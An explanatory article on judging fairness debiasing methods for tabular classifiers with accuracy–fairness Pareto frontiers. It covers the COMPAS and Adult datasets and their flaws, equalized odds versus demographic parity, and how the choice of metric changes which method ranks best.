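# Comparing fairness debiasing methods with accuracy–fairness Pareto frontiers on Adult, COMPAS and other tabular benchmarks

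## What is compared, and what a Pareto frontier shows

A binary classifier is a program that answers a yes-or-no question about each case, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Developers usually train classifiers for accuracy, and the resulting classifiers often make more errors, or different kinds of errors, about some groups of people than about others. Debiasing methods change a classifier's training data, training process or outputs to reduce these differences. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications on such methods.

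Reducing the differences between groups tends to lower accuracy, so methods can't be judged on accuracy or fairness alone. Researchers plot each trained classifier as a point, with accuracy on one axis and a measure of group disparity on the other, and compare how close each method's points come to the corner with high accuracy and low disparity. The Pareto frontier is roughly the edge of the points nearest that corner.

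### Counting errors by group

The data in these comparisons are mostly tabular. Each row is a person, and each column is a fact about that person, such as age, occupation or number of earlier offences. One column holds the label, which is the outcome the classifier predicts. In Adult, a table drawn from US census records, the label is whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In COMPAS, it is whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, had a new arrest within two years, which is not quite the same as a new offence. A learning algorithm fits a model to rows with known labels. The model typically gives each new row a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. A "positive" prediction is a yes, which is favourable to the person in Adult but unfavourable in COMPAS.

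The COMPAS data are named after a commercial risk score that courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 study by the American news organisation ProPublica that compared the scores with whether defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a positive prediction. A confusion matrix is a table with four cells, one for each combination of predicted and actual outcome.

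| | Black defendants, low risk | Black defendants, higher risk | White defendants, low risk | White defendants, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 (true negatives) | 805 (false positives) | 1,139 (true negatives) | 349 (false positives) |
| New arrest | 532 (false negatives) | 1,369 (true positives) | 461 (false negatives) | 505 (true positives) |

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. By this measure, the score appears to perform about equally well for both groups.

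Two other rates give a different result. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. It was 72% for Black defendants (1,369 of the 1,901 with a new arrest) and 52% for white defendants (505 of 966). The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive, and it was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. So among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk, while among those with a new arrest, white defendants were more often labeled low risk.

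The protected attribute in this example is race. A fairness metric compares outcomes between protected groups, which here are Black and white defendants. Sex is the other common protected attribute.

### Two conditions, and why accuracy does not deliver them

The condition that these comparisons most often test is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced to machine learning. It requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across protected groups. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the protected attribute, with two groups 0 and 1. Then equalized odds is

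P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Demographic parity is the older condition and ignores the true label. It requires the classifier to label the same share of each group positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The COMPAS score satisfies neither demographic parity nor equalized odds. It put 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants in the higher-risk category, and its true and false positive rates each differed by about 20 percentage points between the two groups.

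Some of this would happen with any accurate predictor, because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of actual positives. In the table, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. A perfect predictor would flag exactly those people, so it would miss demographic parity by 12 points. It would still meet equalized odds, since its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups. Hardt and colleagues argued against demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect predictor, and because a classifier can satisfy it by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but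 hard to motivate for predicting reoffending.

No real classifier is perfect, though, and once there are errors the base rates cause trouble for equalized odds too. Chouldechova derives the reason from the confusion matrix. Let p be a group's base rate and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people labelled positive who really are positive. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, arithmetic alone gives

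FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

Suppose a classifier has a PPV of 60% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. No change to the classifier's design can close that gap while PPV and true positive rate stay equal across the groups. This explains much of the dispute over ProPublica's report. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended its score by showing that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group (63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants in ProPublica's own counts). ProPublica pointed to the unequal error rates. Both descriptions were correct, and with these base rates an imperfect score with equal PPV in both groups could not also have had equal error rates.

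Under the formula, a classifier can still satisfy equalized odds, but it has to give up something else. A classifier that predicts "no" for everyone satisfies it, because its rates are equal in every group, but is useless. The same is true of one that flips a coin, an example from *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020). Some trained models end up with the same problem. The equalized-odds gap measures how far a classifier departs from equalized odds, though papers compute it in several ways. In the COMPAS experiments of *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), one method reached a gap of exactly zero with an accuracy of 50.0%, while another had a gap of about 0.045 and an accuracy of 56.5%. Reporting the gap without the accuracy would have made the first look like the better method.

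### The three stages of intervention

Debiasing can act at three stages of building a classifier. Preprocessing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling or reweighting some rows. In-processing changes the training algorithm so that it accounts for group disparity as well as error. Postprocessing changes the trained model's decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a separate score threshold for each group.

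Hort and colleagues found 123 publications that used preprocessing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used postprocessing, with some publications counted in more than one category. The methods have different practical requirements. To apply group-specific thresholds, for example, the user needs each person's group at the time of the decision, but may not have that information or may not lawfully use it. A plot of accuracy against disparity leaves out these requirements and shows only how the finished classifier performs, so it can compare methods of all three kinds.

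### Dominance and the frontier

One classifier's pair of values, its performance and its fairness gap, is its operating point. Here are five invented ones.

| Operating point | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.06 |

A point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. B dominates C because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. D dominates E because it is equally accurate and has a smaller gap. Anyone who cares only about accuracy and the gap can discard C and E. No point dominates A, B or D, so these three make up the Pareto frontier.

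A model on the frontier does not necessarily dominate every model off it. A is on the frontier and C is not, but A does not dominate C, because C's gap is much smaller. C is off the frontier only because B dominates it, and would be on it if B had not been trained.

The term "Pareto frontier" is used in two ways, and only one depends on which models are in the set. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, define the frontier over all possible decision rules for a given population, so no method can pass it. An experimenter has only a finite collection of trained models, and keeps the ones that no other model in the collection dominates. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) rightly calls the result an approximation. When Wilms and Heitz ran a published in-processing algorithm on Adult, with disparity measured as the difference in positive rates, its best points formed a frontier only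 when compared with each other. They then tried 100 thresholds for each sex on the scores of a plain logistic regression, and the frontier from those 10,000 combinations clearly dominated the algorithm's.

Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by two points, which is 200 extra wrong decisions in every 10,000, and cuts the gap by 0.12. Moving from B to D adds another 400 wrong decisions and cuts the gap by only 0.06. The choice among A, B and D depends on what a wrong decision does to a person and how much unequal error rates matter in that setting, and the plot shows neither.

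One can express this judgement as a weight λ, the amount of accuracy one would give up to reduce the gap by one unit. Each point's score is then its accuracy minus λ times its gap. A scores highest when λ is below 1/6, B when it is between 1/6 and 2/3, and D when it is above 2/3. Someone still has to choose λ. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, likewise argues that frontier methods in general are a great help in identifying the options, but that there is no technical answer to which one to take.

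A weighted sum can also miss points on the frontier. If B's accuracy were 0.81 instead of 0.84, no point would dominate it, but no value of λ would select it either, because A or D would always score higher. According to *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, many existing debiasing methods in effect optimise a weighted sum of this kind and have the same limitation.

People who disagree about fairness may also want information that the two axes leave out. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, consider designers with different aims: one minimises total error, another minimises the difference between the groups' error rates, and a third, after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the error rate of whichever group fares worse. The third cannot use the table to choose between A, B and D, because it does not give each group's error rate. A gap can close because the classifier gets better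 for the worse-off group or because it gets worse for the other group. Liang and colleagues plot their frontier using each group's error rate, and show that it can include a stretch along which both groups' errors rise while the difference between them falls. This can happen when the input data are so uninformative about one group that even the algorithm best suited to that group makes more errors on it than on the other. A designer who wants to minimise the difference might accept a point on that stretch, but the Rawlsian designer would reject it.

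### Where the practice came from

Statistical tests of group fairness are older than machine learning. Hort and colleagues point to work in the 1960s and 1970s on the fairness of educational and hiring tests, some of which already used measures based on the confusion matrix. The current wave of research began in 2016. In May, ProPublica published its COMPAS analysis and the data behind it, which gave researchers both a public dataset and an argument about fairness to examine. In October, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a formal condition that matched ProPublica's complaint about error rates and a simple postprocessing method to satisfy it.

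Hort and colleagues counted fewer than ten publications a year on debiasing classifiers between 2009 and 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) write that the 2016 paper led to hundreds of others "purporting to improve over the postprocessing baseline."

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) gave an early example of the now standard plot in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They ran their in-processing method at many settings on Adult, COMPAS and two other tabular datasets, and plotted test error against the violation of each fairness condition, with older methods on the same axes. Relabelling the training data often gave dominated points. Reweighting the data gave points on the frontier, but often left a large disparity. Their own method generally matched or dominated the rest "up to statistical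 uncertainty". That qualification matters because the classifiers differed far less in error than in disparity on every dataset.

The design has changed little since. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) presents a new method and tests it on two datasets of face photographs and two tabular datasets, Adult and COMPAS, measuring accuracy and the demographic parity gap.

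## The Adult and COMPAS data and what their labels can stand for

Many comparisons of debiasing methods use Adult, COMPAS or both. By 2021, Adult had appeared in more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, *Retiring Adult*, 2021). COMPAS is also still used, for instance as the real-world case study in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). Both datasets have faults that change the numbers on a frontier plot, and in COMPAS the label itself has faults.

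### What the two tables contain

Adult usually has 45,222 rows after cleaning and COMPAS has 6,172, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021).

| | Adult | COMPAS, two-year file |
|---|---|---|
| Source | US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey | Court, jail and prison records that ProPublica matched to COMPAS scores |
| Date | 1994 | Scores from 2013 and 2014, arrests up to March 2016 |
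| Rows as published | 48,842 | 7,214 |
| Rows after usual cleaning | 45,222 | 6,172 |
| Positive label | Income above $50,000 a year | New arrest within two years |
| Share positive after cleaning | 25% | 45% |
| Share positive by group, before cleaning | About 11% of women, 30% of men, 12% of Black people | 51% of Black defendants, 39% of white defendants |
| Usual protected attributes | Sex, race, sometimes age | Race, sex |

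Adult has 14 features: age, type of employer, education (in two columns), marital status, occupation, position in the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly working hours, native country, and a weight that the Census Bureau uses to make its sample represent the population. Le Quy and colleagues leave out the weight, as several earlier papers did. Values are missing in 3,620 rows, mostly for occupation and type of employer. Many researchers delete those rows, which leaves 45,222. Others keep them or don't say what they did.

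Ding and colleagues place Adult's $50,000 threshold at the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. So about 11% of women earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of people overall. Women make up a third of the rows, so the share among men must be about 30%.

ProPublica built the COMPAS data from 11,757 people whom Broward County had assessed before trial, matching them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It then made a smaller file for studying new arrests within two years. That file has 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, so a study that compares only these two groups leaves out 1,064 people, or 15% of the file. Many papers also apply a filter from ProPublica's published code, which mainly removes people who were screened more than 30 days before or after their arrest. The features typically include age, sex, race,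 the number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Researchers who use COMPAS as a benchmark usually train new classifiers to predict new arrests rather than evaluate Northpointe's score.

### Adult's cut-off at $50,000

Adult's documentation gives its source only as the "1994 Census database". Ding and colleagues traced it to the Current Population Survey by matching its columns, one at a time, against more than 400 candidate variables. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns and a very close one for native country. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and gives each person's income in dollars, whereas Adult records only whether income is above a cut-off. This let them test the effect of changing the cut-off.

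The median income in 1994 was $26,000, so $50,000 is a high threshold, and few women or Black people in the data earn more than that. As a result, a standard logistic regression trained on Adult is right for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, compared with 85% of people overall, whereas models often do worse on disadvantaged groups. These high accuracies are weak evidence that the model predicts well, because predicting that every woman earns $50,000 or less would already be right about 89% of the time.

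Ding and colleagues varied the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each cut-off they trained a gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, and then applied one debiasing method from each stage. For preprocessing they used learning fair representations, which re-encodes each row so that it carries little information about the person's group. They used the method of Agarwal and colleagues for in-processing and the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues for post-processing. Reaching demographic parity or equal true positive rates reduced accuracy much more with the cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000. The relation between fairness metrics also changed. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs there were so few positives that the confidence intervals for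 that gap became too wide to compare methods usefully.

Part of this may come from tuning. Ding and colleagues chose the preprocessing method's settings at $50,000 and used them at every cut-off, which could have made it perform worse at the others. But group-specific thresholds need no such settings, and the loss of accuracy from using them also depended on the cut-off. A loss of accuracy measured on Adult is therefore the loss at a $50,000 cut-off in 1994. Estimating how much accuracy is lost to fairness in income prediction generally would require repeating the comparison at several cut-offs.

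### The sampling error in ProPublica's two-year file

ProPublica's two-year file records whether each person had a new arrest within two years of screening, which requires two years of arrest records for everyone in it. Those records ended around 1 April 2016, so the file should include only people screened by 1 April 2014. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had applied this cut-off to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. The file therefore contains 998 people screened after the cut-off, all of whom have a new arrest.

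Removing them lowers the share of people with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%. Among Black defendants it falls from 51% to 43%, and among white defendants from 39% to 30%. The positive predictive value of Northpointe's score falls from 61% to 52%.

The correction hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica reported. It removes only people with a new arrest, so the false positive rate stays the same in both groups. The true positive rate barely changes because 62% of the 998 people removed had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of the other people with a new arrest. Barenstein concludes that ProPublica's main finding still holds.

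The score's accuracy also barely changes, from 65.4% in the original file to 65.8% in the corrected one, but its lead over predicting "no new arrest" for everyone shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. That constant prediction is right for 54.9% of people in the original file and 63.8% in the corrected one.

The error may matter more for a benchmark than it did for ProPublica's article. Northpointe developed its score before ProPublica built the file, so the error couldn't affect the score. But a new classifier learns from the file, and an inflated arrest rate will tend to make it label more people positive. The usual cleaning leaves 6,172 rows and doesn't correct the error, because 45% of the people in those rows have a new arrest, which is still the inflated rate.

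### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Barenstein's correction takes one line of code, but *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes problems that can't be fixed this way, because solving them would require information that nobody recorded.

The main problem with COMPAS is its label. A court deciding whether to release someone before trial wants to know whether that person will flee or commit a crime, especially a violent one. Nobody can observe all crimes, so COMPAS records arrests instead. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, and a person who offends in a heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested. The error in the label is therefore related to race, and researchers use this same label to measure gaps between racial groups. Restricting the label to violent crime doesn't clearly solve this, since Bao and colleagues cite evidence that arrest rates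 for violent offences also vary with race. The label's two-year window also doesn't match the court's decision, because it includes arrests made long after the original case has closed and pretrial release is no longer at issue.

The features have related problems. The number of earlier arrests reflects policing as well as behaviour. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said she could infer from three past arrests only that a Black man had been living in the city, but saw them as a very bad sign for a white man. Race, the protected attribute, is also uncertain. Research on other criminal-justice data found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except the people they designated as Black, and the COMPAS data list Hispanic as a race, although it is usually classed as an ethnicity.

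Some outcomes are missing because courts can observe whether people are arrested again only if they are not in detention. If judges detain Black and white defendants at different rates for the same risk, the defendants with known outcomes are not comparable across the two groups.

Bao and colleagues conclude that data of this kind are a poor fit for benchmarking, even when researchers make no claims about courts, because performance measured on them is statistically biased. Other researchers accept the criticism but continue to use the data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) improves on a method that earlier researchers had demonstrated on COMPAS, so it reports COMPAS results, but only as a technical comparison and with a warning that reliable ground truth does not exist. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits COMPAS with drawing attention to fairness but identifies several limitations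 in its continued use as an all-purpose benchmark.

Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their large comparison, citing severe problems with how the data was produced. These included measurement biases and label leakage, where the features contain information about the outcome. They also rejected German Credit, another common benchmark, because it has only 1,000 rows, dates from 1973 to 1975, and encodes sex in a way that makes it impossible to recover accurately.

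Continuity is a fair reason to report a COMPAS result alongside others, but a weak reason to rely on it. If one method is a point or two more accurate than another on COMPAS, it is better at predicting arrests in a file that includes 998 people who should have been excluded, and it may not be better at predicting anything else.

### How much the preparation of the data matters

Researchers who use the same dataset often use different versions of it. In *FFB*, a benchmark of in-processing methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) collected the accuracies that five papers had reported on Adult. The lowest were about 0.68 (Feldman and colleagues, 2015) and 0.70 (Zemel and colleagues, 2013), and the other three were about 0.82, 0.83 and 0.85. On German Credit, the accuracies ranged from 0.69 to 0.78.

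Han and colleagues attribute the spread to inconsistent preparation and inconsistent splits between training and test data. This can only be part of the explanation, because the five papers also tested different debiasing methods. Answering "no" for everyone in the cleaned Adult data is right about 75% of the time, which is better than the two lowest results. Deleting the rows with missing values can't explain the full gap of 0.17 between the highest and lowest figures. Those rows are 7.4% of the data, so leaving them out of the test data can't change a given classifier's accuracy by more than 7.4 percentage points, even if it gets all of them wrong and all the others right. Much of the gap must come from the classifiers, the debiasing or larger differences in set-up. The collection doesn't isolate the effect of preparation, but it shows that copying a competing method's accuracy from an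 old paper onto a new plot is unsafe.

Papers also differ in smaller ways in how they prepare the data, and some of these differences directly affect the fairness axis. Le Quy and colleagues divide Adult into white and non-white people, in a ratio of 6.2 to 1. Han and colleagues use the same 45,222 rows but report a ratio of 9.2 to 1 for race, so they must have drawn the groups differently. A gap "by race" therefore compares different groups in the two papers.

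COMPAS varies more between papers. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) lists 7,215 rows and seven features, while Han and colleagues use 6,172 rows and 405 features after preparation. A classifier given 405 features has many more ways to infer a defendant's race or memorise individuals than one given seven.

The remedy is to rerun every method, including the old ones, on one prepared file with the same splits. Publishing that file or the code that makes it also helps, because "we used Adult" doesn't specify which rows, columns and groups were used.

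### The census replacements

Ding and colleagues also built replacements for Adult. Their Python package, folktables, defines five prediction tasks using data from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and recipients are legally required to answer. The table gives each task's size in the 2018 national data, the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, and the accuracy of gradient boosting.

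| Task | What the classifier predicts | Rows | Constant answer | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago, among people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
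| ACSTravelTime | A commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task is available for all fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that it can replace Adult, but by 2018 about 37% of the people in the data earned more than that, so the cut-off is less extreme than in Adult. The package also offers other cut-offs. All of the data are American. The later FairGround corpus, with 44 datasets, is broader.

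A large dataset can still be a poor test of debiasing methods. On ACSMobility, gradient boosting is only two points more accurate than a constant prediction, which leaves little accuracy to trade for fairness. Some tasks also have hardly any disparity to remove. Han and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on smaller samples of these tasks and found a demographic parity gap between the sexes of only 0.6 percentage points on ACSEmployment and 0.2 on ACSMobility. They advise against using either task to assess fairness methods. For ACSEmployment, that advice depends on the metric, because the same network had an equalized-odds gap of 10.8 points. Before choosing a task, it makes sense to measure the undebiased model's gap in the metric that the comparison will use.

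### Moving between states and years

Ding and colleagues used the 50 states to test whether a result from one population holds in another. They trained gradient boosting on ACSIncome in each state and applied the same three debiasing methods as before, now to remove the demographic parity gap by race. The methods' effects differed widely, so results from a single state would have depended on which state was chosen. Learning fair representations cut the gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group-specific thresholds reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by close to five in others.

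They then trained in one state and tested in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap could each go up or down unpredictably. Thresholds that achieved demographic parity in the training state often failed to do so in other states. This is unsurprising, because developers fit thresholds to the score distributions of particular groups in a particular place. But the undebiased models were just as unpredictable.

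Time mattered much less. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, while the demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant, with or without debiasing. This result may not hold over more than four years or through a shock like the pandemic that followed.

Results also depend on whether a method is applied nationally or state by state. Thresholds fitted once for the whole country gave 79.2% accuracy with a gap of 0.3 points between white and Black people. Fitting a separate model and thresholds in each state gave 80.2% accuracy with a gap of 0.6 points in the other direction. But the undebiased model improved by about as much when fitted by state, from 81.7% to 82.8%, so the gain comes from modelling the states separately and is not evidence for the debiasing method. On a frontier plot, though, the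 same method would appear better if trained state by state than if trained nationally.

Newer and larger data did not shrink the disparities either. On the reconstruction of Adult, with 49,531 rows, gradient boosting correctly identified 58.0% of high earners among white people and 46.5% among Black people. On the 2018 ACSIncome data, with about 1.6 million rows, it identified 66.5% and 51.7%. Both rates rose, but the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues explain that such features cannot fully predict income, so some errors will remain however much data one collects, and the design of the model determines whom they affect.

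Someone comparing methods can easily repeat an experiment across the states. If one method's frontier lies above another's in 45 of the 50 states, that is much better evidence than a single plot for the whole country.

### Whether the trade-off comes from the labels

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the recorded label. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan pointed out an inconsistency. Researchers cite biased labels as a reason to debias a classifier, then judge the debiased classifier by its agreement with those same labels. Wick and colleagues argue that if the labels are biased, so is the accuracy measured against them.

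An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified. The records are correct for the first group but list 20 of the 50 qualified people in the second as unqualified. One classifier's predictions match the records exactly, and another's match the applicants' true qualifications.

| Classifier | Labels used for testing | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap (larger rate difference) |
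|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | Recorded | 100% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reproduces the records | True | 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Identifies the qualified | Recorded | 90% | 0 | 0.29 |
| Identifies the qualified | True | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Demographic parity appears to lower accuracy by ten points when classifiers are tested on the recorded labels. But the classifier with parity is more accurate when tested on the true labels, so the apparent trade-off came from errors in the recorded labels.

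Equalized odds fares worse because both axes depend on the label. Measured against the recorded labels, a classifier that copies the records has perfect accuracy and no equalized-odds gap. It therefore dominates the classifier that is right about everyone, and the frontier would exclude the better classifier. Demographic parity avoids this problem on the fairness axis because it ignores the label, but it has the weaknesses that Hardt and colleagues described.

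Wick and colleagues tested the argument by adding increasing amounts of bias to data and scoring classifiers on the unbiased version. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports that fairness and the F1 score, a measure of how well a classifier finds the positives without false alarms, rose together on the fair data. But when the bias lay in which people were in the data rather than in their labels, every fairness-aware method failed except a semi-supervised one, which also learns from unlabelled examples. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) objected that the semi-supervised method assumes fair unlabelled data, which may be hard to find, and that all the experiments were synthetic.

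A test on real data needs two labels for each person, one biased and one less so. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a rare dataset of this kind, which Lenders and Calders had built from records of 856 pupils. Lenders and Calders asked people to guess from some facts about each pupil whether the pupil would succeed at school. The guesses serve as the biased labels, and the pupils' actual results as the less biased ones. Defrance and colleagues trained a small neural network on the guesses, applied debiasing methods at several strengths, and tested each classifier against both sets of labels. They averaged the results over five seeds with different splits.

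They found the familiar trade-off when they measured accuracy against the guesses, but when they measured it against the actual results, accuracy rose as the disparity fell. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses also did worse on the actual results. This second finding is more troubling for a comparison of methods, because it shows that the biased label changed their ranking rather than making them all look worse by the same amount.

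However, the evidence is thin. The paper plots these results but gives no table of accuracies, so the size of the gain is hard to state. The test sets are also small. If they held a fifth of the 856 pupils, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The school results probably contain some bias too, as Defrance and colleagues acknowledge. Strangers guessing from a few facts may also be biased in ways that police officers or loan officers are not.

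How far the argument applies also depends on the dataset. In Adult and ACSIncome, the label is income reported in a survey. Women's lower incomes may reflect discrimination, but the label is still a reasonably accurate record of who earned more than $50,000. Defrance and colleagues accordingly say that the census data have other biases but no label bias. If the task is to predict income, the accuracy lost on Adult is probably a real loss. If income stands in for something else, such as whether someone deserves a loan, the argument applies again. It applies fully to COMPAS, because arrest stands in for crime and the error in the label probably differs by race.

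Debiasing on COMPAS could raise or lower accuracy on the true labels, depending on how the recorded labels are wrong, which nobody knows. Bao and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that enforcing fairness on labels whose error rate differs between groups can reduce both accuracy and fairness as measured on the true labels. The invented example shows how this can happen with equalized odds, because a method that minimises the recorded gap would move towards the classifier that copies the records. As a partial solution, Bao and colleagues point to a sensitivity analysis proposed by Fogliato and colleagues. The researcher assumes various amounts of label error, recomputes the results under each, and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

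## Choosing the two axes: accuracy, macro-F1 and the equalized-odds gap

A frontier plot reduces each classifier to two numbers, one for predictive performance and one for fairness. Researchers use several formulas for each, and the choice can change which method ranks best. The decision threshold can also change the ranking, since adjusting it shifts both numbers without retraining.

### Measures of performance

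The usual measures for yes-or-no decisions all come from the confusion matrix, which counts true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

Accuracy weights every person equally, so the more common class has more influence on it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that the classifier gets right. F1 combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value and ignores true negatives. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with each class treated as the positive class.

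F1 depends on which class the researcher calls positive. In KDDCensus, a census table in Han and colleagues' benchmark, about 94% of rows have the label coded as positive. Predicting "positive" for every row would give an F1 of 96.7%, so their ordinary neural network's 97.3% is only 0.6 points better. Macro-F1 avoids this problem because swapping the two classes doesn't change it.

Here is an invented classifier tested on 1,000 people in two groups.

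| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Actual negatives | 400 | 320 | 720 |
| True positives | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| False positives | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.643 |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.106 |

The classifier correctly classifies 180 positives and 644 negatives, so its accuracy is 0.824. Its F1 is 360/536, or 0.672, for the positive class and 1,288/1,464, or 0.880, for the negative class, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.776. Its balanced accuracy is 0.769.

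### The constant classifier

A classifier that predicts "no" for everyone has no equalized-odds gap. On the same 1,000 people it compares with the trained classifier as follows.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Larger rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.20 |
| Always "no" | 0.720 | 0.500 | 0.419 | 0 |

A classifier that always predicts the majority class is right about 75% of the time on Adult and 55% on COMPAS, while the ordinary networks that Han and colleagues trained reached about 85% and 67%. The useful range of accuracy is therefore only about 10 points on Adult and 12 on COMPAS. A debiasing method that lowers accuracy by two points on Adult loses a fifth of the ordinary network's lead over always predicting the majority class.

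The range is wider on macro-F1. The accuracy and F1 that Han and colleagues report for Adult imply a macro-F1 of about 0.79, against 0.43 for the constant classifier. But random variation tends to grow with the range. Over their ten runs on Adult, the standard deviation was 0.34 points for accuracy and 0.75 for F1.

The constant classifier also provides a trivial way to trade accuracy for fairness. If we answer "no" to a random half of the people and use the trained classifier for the rest, the true-positive and false-positive rates halve in both groups. The gap therefore halves from 0.20 to 0.10, and accuracy falls to 0.772, midway between the two classifiers. Other proportions give the rest of the straight line between the two points. A debiasing method whose points lie on or below that line does no better than random refusals. Defrance and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, Fairea,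 that similarly uses randomly altered predictions as a baseline.

Rescaling the axes can hide how close the constant classifier comes to the ordinary model's accuracy. To pool several datasets in one plot, Han and colleagues express each model's accuracy and gap relative to the ordinary model's. A constant classifier then keeps 88% of the ordinary model's accuracy on Adult and almost 99% on KDDCensus, with no gap. Marking the constant classifier on each dataset's plot keeps readers from mistaking such a result for successful debiasing.

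### Three versions of the equalized-odds gap

Equalized odds compares two rates across groups, so a single gap has to combine two differences. ΔTPR is the absolute difference between the groups' true positive rates, and ΔFPR is the absolute difference between their false positive rates. In the example, ΔTPR is 0.20 and ΔFPR is 0.10.

Maximum: max(ΔTPR, ΔFPR) = 0.20

Mean: ½ × (ΔTPR + ΔFPR) = 0.15

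Sum: ΔTPR + ΔFPR = 0.30

The sum is always twice the mean, so the two rank classifiers identically, but the maximum can rank them differently. A classifier with differences of 0.20 and 0 has a maximum of 0.20 and a mean of 0.10, while one with differences of 0.12 and 0.12 has 0.12 for both. The second classifier therefore ranks better by the maximum but worse by the mean.

Two widely used Python packages, Fairlearn and AIF360, offer several versions between them, sometimes under similar names.

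| Source | Name of the metric | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | equalized_odds_difference | Maximum by default, mean as an option |
| AIF360 | equalized_odds_difference | Maximum |
| AIF360 | average_abs_odds_difference | Mean |
| AIF360 | average_odds_difference | Mean of the signed differences |
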